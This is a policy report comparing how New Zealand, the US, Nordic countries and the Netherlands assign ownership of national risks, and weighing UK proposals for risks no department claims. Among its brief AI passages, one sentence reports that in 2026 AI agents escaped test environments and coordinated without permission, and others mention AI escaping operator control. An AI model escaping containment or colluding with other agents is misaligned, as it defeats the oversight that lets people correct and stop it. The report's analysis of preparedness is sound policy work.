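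Separating long-term work from emergency response is most useful when several kinds of infrastructure fail for a long time. Two ministries share the long-term work on water, transport, energy and telecommunications, but the National Emergency Management Agency leads the response to any infrastructure failure. If a power cut stopped the water supply, the government would not have to choose between an energy lead and a water lead. The two ministries would still have to coordinate their plans beforehand.

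A coordination agency has no more control over other ministries' budgets than a British lead department has. But it must report regularly to DPMC on how well the government is managing the risk, and refer any gaps to DPMC, a board of agency heads or ministers. The cabinet also created a National Resilience Board in 2025, chaired by the head of DPMC, to deal with problems and trade-offs that cross departments. A route like this could have helped British energy officials when they asked other departments for their space weather plans and got few replies.

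Some risks have more than one coordinator. Three bodies share coordination of the risk of attacks on space systems, and three share coordination of the risk of major trade disruption, so it could again be unclear who is responsible for each risk as a whole.

DPMC runs the process for identifying risks, and the coordination agencies watch for new developments in their areas. An outside researcher who identified a new danger would therefore still have to persuade an official. The register has shrunk from 42 risks to 28, though officials may have merged entries rather than removed risks.

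Loss of control of AI fits this system only partly. The nearest entry, which DPMC coordinates, covers disruption from the adoption or misuse of new technologies. DPMC's examples include automated cyber attacks and disinformation, but not an AI system that its operators cannot stop. The list of crisis leads has no entry for AI either. In a major cyber incident, the organisation under attack leads, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. That arrangement would be awkward if an AI agent broke into dozens of organisations at once, because each would lead its own response.

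No inquiry has yet examined the 2025 roles, but a government inquiry into the response to Cyclone Gabrielle and other storms concluded in 2024 that the emergency management system was not fit for purpose. Later that year, a royal commission on Covid-19 called for a central team to coordinate pandemic preparations across government.

### Choosing a lead when nobody has the job

In New Zealand, the lack of an assigned lead agency is one of the official reasons for activating ODESC, the committee system that senior officials use for national crises. The agencies then decide together which of them is best placed to lead, or the chair asks one of them to do it.

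Officials used this procedure in September 2017, when a privately owned pipeline carrying fuel to Auckland ruptured. The supply disruption lasted ten days, with cancelled flights and fuel rationing. No agency had been designated to lead, so officials confirmed the business ministry as the lead. The defence force provided tanker drivers and a naval ship that could carry diesel. Transport officials and the police worked out routes through the city with the council, and two agencies dealt with visas for stranded travellers. During carbon dioxide shortages in 2023 and 2024, the business ministry again agreed to lead on a problem that no agency had been assigned.

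DPMC also tells every agency to think of itself as a potential lead. In January 2021, for example, the central bank discovered that hackers had stolen sensitive files and ended up leading the government's response. In a very large and complex crisis, officials can decide against having a single lead agency and use another model.

This procedure fills a gap quickly, but in these cases it did so only after the problem had begun. An agency that becomes the lead on the first day of a crisis has had no time to write a plan, build up supplies or hold an exercise. This lack of preparation was tolerable for a broken pipeline because the business ministry already knew the fuel companies, but it would be much more serious for a danger that no agency had studied. DPMC can also assign leads for emerging risks before a crisis, which would avoid the problem if officials recognised the danger in time.

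In the United States, the federal emergency agency, FEMA, coordinates the response to disasters that the president declares under the Stafford Act, the main disaster law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), the president or the homeland security secretary can also send FEMA to other incidents. This happened eleven times in 2022 and 2023.

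American governments have long disagreed about how far this role should extend. In 1978 President Carter declared an emergency at Love Canal in New York state, where buried chemical waste had leaked into homes and a school. Two years later he did the same when thousands of Cubans arrived in Florida by boat, and FEMA set up a centre to process them. The law at the time covered any "other catastrophe", but critics doubted that Congress had meant it for events like these. The definition of a major disaster now covers only natural catastrophes and, whatever the cause, fires, floods and explosions.

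FEMA gives the president an organisation that can move people and supplies and coordinate federal agencies. It does not need expertise in the hazard, because other agencies can provide it. But the Congressional Research Service notes concerns about staff shortages and the growing number of deployments. An agency that takes on every emergency without an owner can also run short of staff when several happen at once.

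FEMA's future is uncertain. A review council appointed by President Trump reported in May 2026, and members of Congress have proposed changes ranging from making FEMA a cabinet-level agency to abolishing it. In late September its administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as coordinating the emergency services to protect people and property and keep essential operations going (Gardner, 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*). The definition mentions neither preventing disasters nor recovering from them. If FEMA applies it strictly, another body will have to do that work.

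### The responsibility principle

The Nordic countries share the responsibility principle, under which whoever runs a function in normal times also runs it in a crisis. In Norway, the education authorities plan for school closures, hospitals plan for mass casualties, and power companies plan for damaged lines. Under three accompanying principles, organisations should change as little as possible in a crisis, deal with it at the lowest practical level, and cooperate with one another.

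Britain has a weaker version of this rule, under which each department is supposed to handle the effects on its own sector. But it also names a lead department for each risk, and Ed de Minckwitz, the former chief of staff to the deputy prime minister, complained that other departments then stop worrying about it. Departments have less excuse to do so under the Norwegian principle, which starts from the position that all of them are responsible.

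Because the principle divides responsibility by function, a danger that harms every function may have no one responsible for it as a whole. Norway has added some central roles to deal with this. The justice ministry coordinates civil protection and leads in a national civilian crisis unless the government chooses another ministry. Its civil protection directorate writes national crisis scenarios and helps inspect other ministries' preparations. Each critical function, such as the electricity supply, has a ministry mainly responsible for coordinating it.

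An independent commission examined these arrangements after the terrorist attacks of 22 July 2011. Officials had proposed in 2004 closing the street past the main government offices in Oslo, but it was still open seven years later, when a terrorist parked a van bomb there. The commission concluded in 2012 that the authorities could have prevented the bombing by carrying out security measures they had already adopted. Norway made cooperation one of its formal principles the same year.

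In 2021, the country's Coronavirus Commission found that the authorities had known a pandemic was the most likely of the very damaging national crises, but were still not ready for one. Each sector had assessed its own risks, but the government had paid too little attention to how problems in different sectors would combine. Baroness Hallett later reached a similar conclusion about Britain, which had assigned the risk differently.

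The commission still judged that Norway had handled the pandemic well overall, and Norway had far fewer deaths per head than Britain. Good decisions during a crisis can partly make up for poor preparation, especially in a rich country with high trust in government.

Sweden follows the same principle but had many more deaths per head than Norway in the first year of the pandemic, which suggests that the principle does not by itself determine how well a country copes. Sweden's commission found in 2021 that disease control was so decentralised that it was unclear who had overall responsibility when a serious infection reached the country. In 2022 it added that the government should have taken charge of every aspect of the crisis from the start. Since October 2022, Sweden has grouped many of its agencies into preparedness sectors, with one agency coordinating each.

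### Planning by what society needs

Finland also leaves each ministry responsible for its own field, but its main planning document, the Security Strategy for Society, starts from a list of vital functions instead of a list of disasters. There are seven:

- leadership
- international and EU activities
- defence
- internal security
- the economy, infrastructure and security of supply
- the population's capacity to function, and public services
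- psychological resilience

The strategy divides these functions into tasks and assigns them to ministries. The 2017 edition had 57 tasks, and the government adopted a new edition in January 2025.

Making officials responsible for functions, such as food supply, can protect people from dangers that nobody has listed. An official who must keep food available has a reason to hold reserves whether the next shortage results from drought, war or volcanic ash. For example, Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency stores several months' supply of grain, along with fuel and medical goods. Before building such reserves, nobody has to persuade a ministry to sponsor a new risk, write a scenario for it or show that it is likely enough to list.

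Such stocks would give the government time to organise rationing after a disaster that blocked sunlight, though they would run out long before harvests recovered. Planning by function also deals with the effects of a disaster much better than with its causes. It gives a ministry a reason to prepare for the loss of computer networks, but not necessarily a reason to study how an AI system might escape control. Finland therefore still needs a separate risk assessment, which the interior ministry coordinates with other ministries.

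The Security Committee helps coordinate the plans. Its members include the most senior officials of the ministries, the heads of bodies such as the police and the armed forces, and a representative of business. It advises the government and monitors preparations, but it cannot give ministries orders. Regular meetings at this level should make it harder for two ministries to count on the same supplies without noticing.

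Covid-19 gave mixed evidence about the Finnish model. Finland had an early advantage in March 2020 because the government could draw on a stockpile of protective masks, although many of them were old. When the stockpile ran low, the supply agency hurriedly bought more masks from unsuitable suppliers. Tests showed that the new masks were not good enough for hospital use, and the agency's head lost his job.

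There is little evidence on how much this way of planning adds to Finland's preparedness, though foreign admirers often credit it. Finland also has a long border with Russia, military conscription, and memories of fighting the Soviet Union, which would encourage preparation under almost any division of responsibility.

### Giving the assessment to outside analysts

In the Netherlands, the ministries that have to prepare for a risk share the scoring of it with a network of analysts, which has done much of this work since 2011. The network's members include the public health institute RIVM, the research organisation TNO and the Clingendael Institute, a think tank on international affairs. The national coordinator for counterterrorism and security commissions the assessments, and the analysts use a common method to compare very different scenarios. They have also produced horizon scans, which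 look for dangers that ministries may have missed.

This separation changes two of the steps in the British process that most favour departmental habits. Analysts who propose a new scenario are not volunteering for years of work on it, so raising a danger is much less of a burden. They also do not have to find the money to reduce a risk they score highly. The separation is incomplete, because the government still commissions the work, ministries contribute expertise, and ministers decide what to do with the results.

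The network's 2016 assessment rated a severe influenza pandemic among the most serious risks to the country. But the Dutch Safety Board, an independent investigator, found in a 2022 report on the first months of Covid-19 that the country was vulnerable and poorly prepared for a long crisis. The response concentrated on hospitals and gave nursing homes too little attention. The health minister also lacked the power to direct the decentralised healthcare system.

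Independent assessment therefore did not ensure preparation. It also did not keep the Dutch from concentrating on influenza, because outside analysts read the same scientific advice as civil servants. It most clearly helps in finding and comparing risks, especially those that would give a ministry more work.

### American agencies for each infrastructure sector

Unlike Britain, the United States does not give most disasters a single lead department. For infrastructure, it assigns at least one federal agency to each of 16 sectors, such as energy, water and financial services. Nine agencies share these roles. Their duties include assessing risks to the sector, supplying expertise and working with the companies that own most of the infrastructure. CISA, the cyber security agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates across the sectors.

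This is a practical way to deal with industries, since the Treasury knows banks and the Environmental Protection Agency knows water companies. But like British sector plans, it can miss a failure that begins in another sector, so it depends heavily on CISA.

AI was a good test because it affects every sector at once. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the agencies to assess AI's risks to their sectors within 90 days, then annually. CISA's guidance told them to consider attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design, including unintended harmful behaviour. The Government Accountability Office (2024), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared 17 of these assessments, one for each sector and a separate one for elections, with six basic steps in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*.

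| Step | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify the potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match those remedies to the risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The agencies could describe how their sectors used AI and suggest precautions, but none measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be, so they could not tell which precautions mattered most. The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, among other things. The Government Accountability Office also blamed DHS, which did not ask for all six steps in its guidance. The audit is therefore weak evidence that the agencies were unwilling to do the work, but it shows that naming an owner for each sector was not enough to produce a usable assessment of a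 new technology.

DHS agreed to improve the guidance. It had already issued a better template in August 2024, but the template still did not fully cover the likelihood of each risk. Officials planned another update that November. But on 20 January 2025, days before the next assessments were due, President Trump revoked the executive order that required them. It is unclear whether DHS finished the guidance, or whether any agency has since measured the level of risk in its sector.

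The general duties of the sector agencies are more secure because Congress put them into law in 2021. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 confirmed the 16 sectors and made CISA the national coordinator. In March 2025 Trump ordered a review of that policy. He also gave his national security adviser 240 days to coordinate a national risk register covering natural and hostile threats to infrastructure. The register would bring the United States closer to the British approach, but it is unclear whether officials completed it.

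### A law on catastrophic risks

The U.S. Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022, is unusual because it explicitly covers risks to civilisation and human survival. Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act's examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies.

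The homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA must coordinate the assessment. They must work with officials from listed bodies, including the Treasury and NASA, and may add others. The secretary must report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. The report must estimate the total risk over the next 30 years and analyse the most worrying threats separately.

The American law also requires a comprehensive list of potential threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood". A danger does not have to meet a probability threshold or have a sponsoring department before officials consider it. British officials, by contrast, exclude highly unlikely extremes from their scenarios.

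The Act also required a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe, as an annex to the government's main emergency plans. Officials must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. These assumptions cover combined emergencies, which the British register does not score. They should also stop agencies from all planning to rely on the army, or on a power supply that has failed.

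But the law gives nobody much new power. The secretary gains new authority only to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. An earlier version of the bill would have created an interagency committee on catastrophic risk, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. The committee would have identified the dangers, checked whether plans to keep the government running were adequate for each, and developed a response strategy. In the final law, Congress gave the coordination to DHS and FEMA and did not make any agency responsible for preventing each threat.

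DHS and FEMA commissioned *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) from a research centre run by RAND. It came out in late October 2024, about ten months after the law's deadline. Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade. They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall. Human activity was raising the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and seemed to be raising the risk from AI, though they could not tell by how much.

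The quality of the evidence varied widely between risks. Geological records suggest that the largest class of volcanic eruption happens about once every 15,000 years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80 percent. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence on the likelihood or consequences of AI risks, and they chose not to focus on probabilities in the assessment as a whole. That was reasonable given the weak evidence, but it gives officials less help in deciding which risk deserves the most money.

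The assessment lists possible precautions for each threat. For AI, these include developing safer systems, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, and being able to withdraw a system that causes harm. But the AI entry under response and recovery is "not applicable", because it was too uncertain how a disaster might unfold. An agency told to prepare for a loss of control would have had little to start from. Agencies now have more concrete cases to plan for, because in 2026 AI agents escaped test environments and coordinated without permission.

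Willis and colleagues recommended a coordinated research programme, more international cooperation, plans for threats on which there is enough evidence, and planning methods that can cope with uncertainty that research will not resolve. They addressed these main recommendations to "the United States and other countries", not to particular agencies, so each recommendation still needed an owner within the government.

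In September 2026, the U.S. Code's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex* section still required officials to write the annex, but it is unclear whether they have. FEMA must lead an exercise within a year of the annex's completion, and the secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. The law sets no deadline for the annex itself, so DHS can postpone all three without missing a deadline. The next full assessment is not due until about 2033.

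## Proposals to give orphaned risks an owner

Since 2021, two House of Lords committees and the Covid-19 Inquiry have proposed new posts or bodies to take charge of Britain's most serious risks, or to check on the departments that own them. Conservative and Labour ministers rejected the institutions proposed in 2021 and 2024 and gave the Cabinet Office more to do instead. Most of the proposals would improve preparations for risks that already have a lead department, but only some would help with a risk that no department has put forward.

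### The Cabinet Office as co-owner

Baroness Hallett recommended in July 2024 that the government abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies and have the Cabinet Office lead preparations for them. The Cabinet Office would monitor other departments, help them correct problems, and refer any that remained unresolved to a single committee of senior ministers. Unlike the health department, the Cabinet Office works directly for the prime minister, who can settle disputes between ministers.

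In January 2025 the UK government refused to abolish the lead-department model. It wanted to keep a clear line of accountability, and it argued that no organisation could manage such risks alone. The second argument does not address Hallett's proposal, which was for the Cabinet Office to lead the other departments, not replace them. In July the government argued, more convincingly, that duplicating a department's work at the centre could confuse the people who deal with that department. A power company, for example, might not know whether to talk to the energy department or the Cabinet Office.

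Ministers agreed to a larger role for the Cabinet Office, but only for risks with a "catastrophic" impact score in the National Security Risk Assessment. It now shares the planning for each of these risks with the lead department and co-chairs some of the boards that oversee them. It has written an internal plan for each risk, which sets out when it would take over the response, who would do what, and what data they would need. Officials have looked for gaps in departments' existing plans by comparing them with the knock-on effects of these risks. A board can refer problems it cannot resolve to the National Security Council (Resilience), a committee of ministers that the prime minister set up in July 2024.

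The Cabinet Office leads the response to an emergency with catastrophic effects across the whole of society. The Amber Book, the UK Government's crisis handbook, gives only indicative thresholds for this, and the prime minister decides. Reasons to coordinate a response through COBR include disruption in several sectors, a lead department that can no longer cope, and a rare event unlike anything in existing plans. A disaster that nobody had listed as a risk could therefore get central leadership as soon as it struck. If the crisis lasted for months, the prime minister would set up new cabinet committees to manage it.

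The Cabinet Office shares the planning for a risk only after a department has assessed it and it has scored as catastrophic, so this additional role does not include finding risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), every risk in the national assessment still has a lead department that judges its likelihood and impact. The Cabinet Office runs that process, consults experts about what to include, and watches for developing threats. Its staff may well notice a danger that departments have missed, but the Cabinet Office would not become the owner of that risk as a result.

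It is also unclear how far the Cabinet Office owns the risks it shares. In July 2025 the government announced that it now "co-leads" each whole-system risk. But in its main resilience strategy, the Resilience Action Plan, published the same month, it wrote that the Cabinet Office "supports" the planning. In June 2026 a minister spoke of "a shared ownership across Government Departments", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The next month Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told the National Resilience Committee that the Cabinet Office had "co-ownership". The difference matters to anyone who wants to hold a minister to account, because a co-owner has to answer for a risk that a supporter only helps with.

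Parliament has found out little more. In July 2025 a written question asked the Cabinet Office which boards it co-chaired, what they did, which departments belonged to them and how often they met. Abena Oppong-Asare, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied that her department and the lead departments decided case by case which boards to co-chair, but she named none (Parallel Parliament's *Emergencies* (2025)). In another answer on Parallel Parliament, she said that the plans for individual catastrophic risks were internal. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a hostile state could exploit the plan for a national power cut, but a list of boards would reveal much less.

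Exercise Pegasus may provide the first public evidence of how well the arrangement works. It simulated a pandemic in autumn 2025, with the health department in the lead, and was the largest exercise of its kind in British history. The Cabinet Office expects a report on it in winter 2026.

### A chief risk officer

The Lords committee of 2021 proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer, to analyse the country's preparedness independently of the departments, according to a summary by Resilience First (2021), a business network. Banks have a similar post. A bank's chief risk officer monitors the risks that traders take but isn't responsible for their profits, so has less reason to play the risks down.

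The UK Government at first deferred the idea to a wider programme of reform. Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records a minister telling the Lords in January 2023 that the government had "not chosen to establish a new body". The government would instead strengthen the lead-department model and create a ministerial subcommittee on resilience, which the minister presented as following the spirit of the proposal. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had also called for a chief risk officer with real power. James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told that committee in 2023 that this "has not happened", according to UK Parliament.

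The government has since appointed a Head of Resilience, who chairs a monthly board of officials from across government. Its members are directors, two grades below the permanent secretaries who run departments. They can share out work that everyone accepts, but they would find it hard to make a department take on a risk it did not want.

A chief risk officer could at least report publicly that nobody had assessed a serious danger. But the officer would still depend on ministers to choose an owner and fund the work, and ministers can easily ignore a critical report unless they are required to reply.

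### An independent body created by law

*Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reported that Hallett called an independent statutory body the "most important" of her ten recommendations. The body would advise governments on their planning, assess how well prepared the country was, and recommend what capacity it needed. It would also consult voluntary groups and directors of public health about protecting vulnerable people. Hallett wanted a temporary body working within a year, before Parliament had passed the legislation.

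Setting the body up in law would make it hard to abolish. Ministers let their resilience subcommittee lapse before Covid-19, but they would need Parliament's agreement to abolish a statutory body. The Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created in 2008, shows how such a body can influence departments without power over them. It reports to Parliament every year on the government's progress in cutting emissions, and the government must reply.

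In January 2025 ministers accepted the need for independent advice but insisted on keeping decisions about policy and money. By July the UK Government had decided that a new body was unnecessary. Instead, the Cabinet Office would instruct the UK Resilience Academy, the government's training body for emergency work, to convene panels of experts. Each panel, chaired by an outsider, would review documents, interview officials and recommend improvements. The government promised to publish the panels' conclusions and its own response, except where security prevented it.

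The panels could find faults in plans, but they will take whole-system risks one at a time from the classified assessment, so a risk missing from that assessment will not get a panel. The Cabinet Office also has a conflict of interest, because it helps write the plans it asks the academy to review. An independent chair reduces this conflict but does not remove it.

The panels were due to start work in April 2026. Asked in a written question that month which plans the academy had scrutinised in the past year, Dan Jarvis replied that the panels were the government's response to Hallett's recommendation and that the Cabinet Office had developed a programme (Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026)). The Cabinet Office had run a pilot in December 2025, but according to its July 2026 implementation report, it had yet to launch the full programme.

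Hallett also wanted red teams from outside government to challenge official plans. Markson noted that ministers agreed to strengthen red teaming but that they did not mention outsiders. The government has since set up a red team with support from the Government Office for Science, which works for the chief scientific adviser.

Hallett's proposal also has a gap, because the duties she listed for the statutory body do not include searching for new risks. The body could raise a neglected danger in its strategic advice, but Parliament would do better to write a duty to search for new risks into the law. At present, an outsider's best route for raising such a danger may be the standing expert groups that review the national assessment. The UK government promised eight of these groups and said they would be free to set their own agendas, so they could presumably discuss a danger that no department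 had proposed. Five were working by mid-2025.

### A cabinet minister with no other job

In November 2026 the National Resilience Committee recommended a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer with the rank of permanent secretary. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) lists this first among the committee's recommendations. The committee also wanted a single national strategy with measurable objectives, and EconoTimes' *UK Lords Panel Urges Cross-Sector Tests for Emergency Plans* (2026) gives the deadline as six months. London Emergencies Trust's *Lords report warns the UK is underprepared* (2026) adds that the prime minister would make an annual statement to Parliament.

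These proposals respond to a lack of leadership more than a lack of planning. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee found dozens of committees, strategies and action plans with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected to the others. A Chief Resilience Officer of the proposed rank could deal with heads of departments as an equal. The government has already adopted the title, but only for officers in five local areas.

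Under the present system, a minister asked about an orphaned risk can reasonably suggest that it belongs to a colleague. A minister responsible for resilience as a whole, with no other job, would have little excuse for neglecting such a risk, and Parliament would know whom to ask about it.

The government usually takes about two months to reply to a Lords report, and there was no sign of a reply by early December. But Dame Angela Eagle, then the security minister, had argued against the idea when the committee questioned her in July. Her job covered both the Home Office and the Cabinet Office, and she thought this helped her see how crime, terrorism and other emergencies were connected. That argument is fair for risks that involve an enemy but much weaker for a solar storm or a failed harvest. A minister who also deals with terrorism will also often have something more urgent to do.

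Eagle also advised the committee not to get "too hung up on structures", because people in any structure will want more prominence for their own part of it. She was responding to a suggestion by Alex Woodman of the National Fire Chiefs Council that national resilience should have a lead agency. A committee member said Woodman had been bidding for the fire and rescue service to take on the role. The government plans to hold the first meeting of a UK Resilience Forum, with businesses and voluntary groups, in autumn 2026, but the forum cannot take ownership of a risk.

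The new minister would need a budget or legal powers as well as a seat in the cabinet. Without them, the minister would depend on the prime minister's support, as Sir Oliver Letwin did under David Cameron. Colleagues might also find it convenient to blame this minister for failures in departments the minister did not control.

### The case against a central owner

Critics of these proposals usually object that departments have the legal powers, the money and the knowledge of each sector. The objection about powers holds for orphaned risks too. But no department understands the whole of such a risk, so the alternative to a central team that would have to learn about it is no team.

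Hargreaves warned that members of local resilience forums would pass their responsibilities to a new body. The warning also applies to national government, where departments might try to hand over awkward risks that they already own. The long search for a team to deal with solar damage to digital equipment shows how easily a risk can go unclaimed, even without a central body to send it to. Such a body would have made it even easier for officials to decline the risk, but it would also have given the risk an owner for those two and a half years.

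Competition for staff is a more practical difficulty. In 2025 the Cabinet Office merged its long-term resilience team with its crisis team, a few years after separating them. Over the next year, the combined COBR Directorate supported the response to heatwaves, storms, terrorist attacks in Manchester and London, a meningitis outbreak and the effects of the war in the Middle East. The merger may help planners learn from people who handle emergencies. But it also makes it easier to postpone work on a disaster that has never happened, much as preparations for leaving the EU displaced work on pandemics.

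### Planning for consequences, whatever the cause

Britain could follow Finland in planning more for the effects of disasters and less for particular causes. This partly avoids the problem of ownership, because somebody can be responsible for emergency power even if no department owns the risk of a solar storm.

It already does a good deal of this. The National Resilience Planning Assumptions describe what a severe emergency would demand. In 2026 officials assessed 23 response capabilities against these assumptions, with the new red team to challenge them. Local assessments, on subjects including evacuation, water supply and excess deaths, have exposed gaps between local and national plans. The 2026 register also has more information about consequences that many risks share.

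After a 2021 review by the Royal Academy of Engineering, the government promised to pilot a method by 2026 that considers how prepared the country is instead of how likely each risk is. This would suit unfamiliar dangers, because officials can ask, for example, how long the country could manage without computer networks even if nobody can estimate the chance of losing them.

But the planning assumptions rest on reasonable worst case scenarios, so the capabilities may be far too small for a disaster that is not on the list. As an invented example, suppose the largest listed need for emergency food is to feed 2 million people for two weeks, which takes 28 million daily rations. If the whole country lost 30 percent of its food for a year, the shortfall would be about 7.6 billion daily rations, or 270 times as much. A good plan for the smaller emergency might be of little use in the larger one,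 because volunteers can hand out parcels for two weeks, but a year of shortage would require rationing and changes in farming.

Planning for consequences also leaves nobody responsible for preventing the disaster. This is a serious problem for dangers that people create, though it matters little for a volcanic eruption.

### Shared budgets

A common fund would help with risks that do a little harm to many departments. If the Treasury collected a small contribution from every department in advance, no department could save money by waiting for another to pay.

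Britain has pooled money between departments before. From 2015, the Conflict, Stability and Security Fund paid for work by several departments in unstable countries, and the National Security Council set its priorities. No one seems to have formally proposed a similar fund for orphaned risks. The multi-year funding that the Lords recommended in November 2026 would let organisations plan further ahead, but it would not give a department a reason to pay for work outside its responsibilities.

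Departments would probably bid to the fund for projects they already wanted, and nobody would bid for work on a risk without an owner. The government could reserve part of the fund for such risks and let the chief scientific adviser or a central team apply. The government would also have to decide who answers for the spending, because permanent secretaries are accountable to Parliament for their own departments' money.

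### A default owner

The Cabinet Office already leads the response to an emergency by default until the government has confirmed a lead department, but there is no equivalent rule for preparation. The right lead may also change during a response if the main problem changes quickly, as in the Amber Book's example of a fuel shortage that leads to public disorder.

The official review of crisis capabilities in February 2022 came close to addressing the problem of orphaned risks. According to Civil Service World's *'Significant overhaul is needed'*, it proposed a crisis team that would reset expectations about what the Cabinet Office and departments should each do. But the review covered only emergency response and left preparation and recovery for later work, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Crisis Capabilities Review* (2023) shows.

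The government could extend the existing rule to the period before an emergency. For example, if no department had claimed a serious risk within six months of it being reported, the Cabinet Office would own the risk until the prime minister chose a lead. The Cabinet Office would have to write a scenario, have it scored, and answer questions about it in Parliament. Unlike most of the other remedies, this would not depend on a department volunteering.

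Making the Cabinet Office the default owner would also make it easier for departments to stay silent, because each would know that the Cabinet Office would eventually take the risk. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that a default rule in contracts can work well because the parties dislike it, which gives them a reason to reach their own agreement. The government could apply this idea by charging the affected departments for the Cabinet Office's work. The charge might be too small to matter if many departments shared it, so requiring each minister who declined the risk to explain why in writing might be more effective.

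In its 2025 action plan, the UK Government promised to make lead departments explain in their annual reports how they are managing the risks they own. It could extend this requirement to risks that a department has refused.

### One unclaimed risk under each remedy

A huge volcanic eruption could block sunlight and cause a food shortage. If this risk were not in the restricted assessment and a university researcher brought the evidence to the government, it would probably qualify for inclusion with a catastrophic impact score, and would lack only a department to propose it.

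| Remedy | Would it list the risk? | Would it fund preparation? | Would it check the plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office as co-owner | No, it begins after a department has assessed the risk | No | Yes, once the risk is listed |
| Chief risk officer | Could report that it is missing | No | Yes |
| Independent statutory body | Could recommend listing it | No | Yes |
| Cabinet minister for resilience | Could press a department to propose it | Only with a budget | Yes, through the Chief Resilience Officer |
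| Planning for consequences | No | Partly, through general supplies | Only against the demands of listed risks |
| Shared budget | No | Yes, if somebody applies | No |
| Default owner | Yes | Only the first assessment | No, it would be checking its own work |

Under the 2026 arrangements, the Cabinet Office would share the planning once the risk was scored as catastrophic, but nobody would be required to get it scored. A chief risk officer or a statutory body could publish the researcher's warning with more authority than a university could. A cabinet minister could go further and ask the environment department to take ownership of the risk. The department might object that it manages the ordinary food supply, not a worldwide famine, and the minister would then need the prime minister's help.

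General supplies would help in the first weeks. A shared fund could pay for crop research or a seed reserve, but only if a department or scientist applied and the fund's managers thought the danger serious enough.

Only the proposal for a default owner would get the risk listed without waiting for a department to volunteer. The Cabinet Office would then need other departments to act on the plan and a separate body to check the result. Writing the scenario would take the least work, perhaps a few months for a small team, and until it was done, officials could not say how much seed or grain the country needed.
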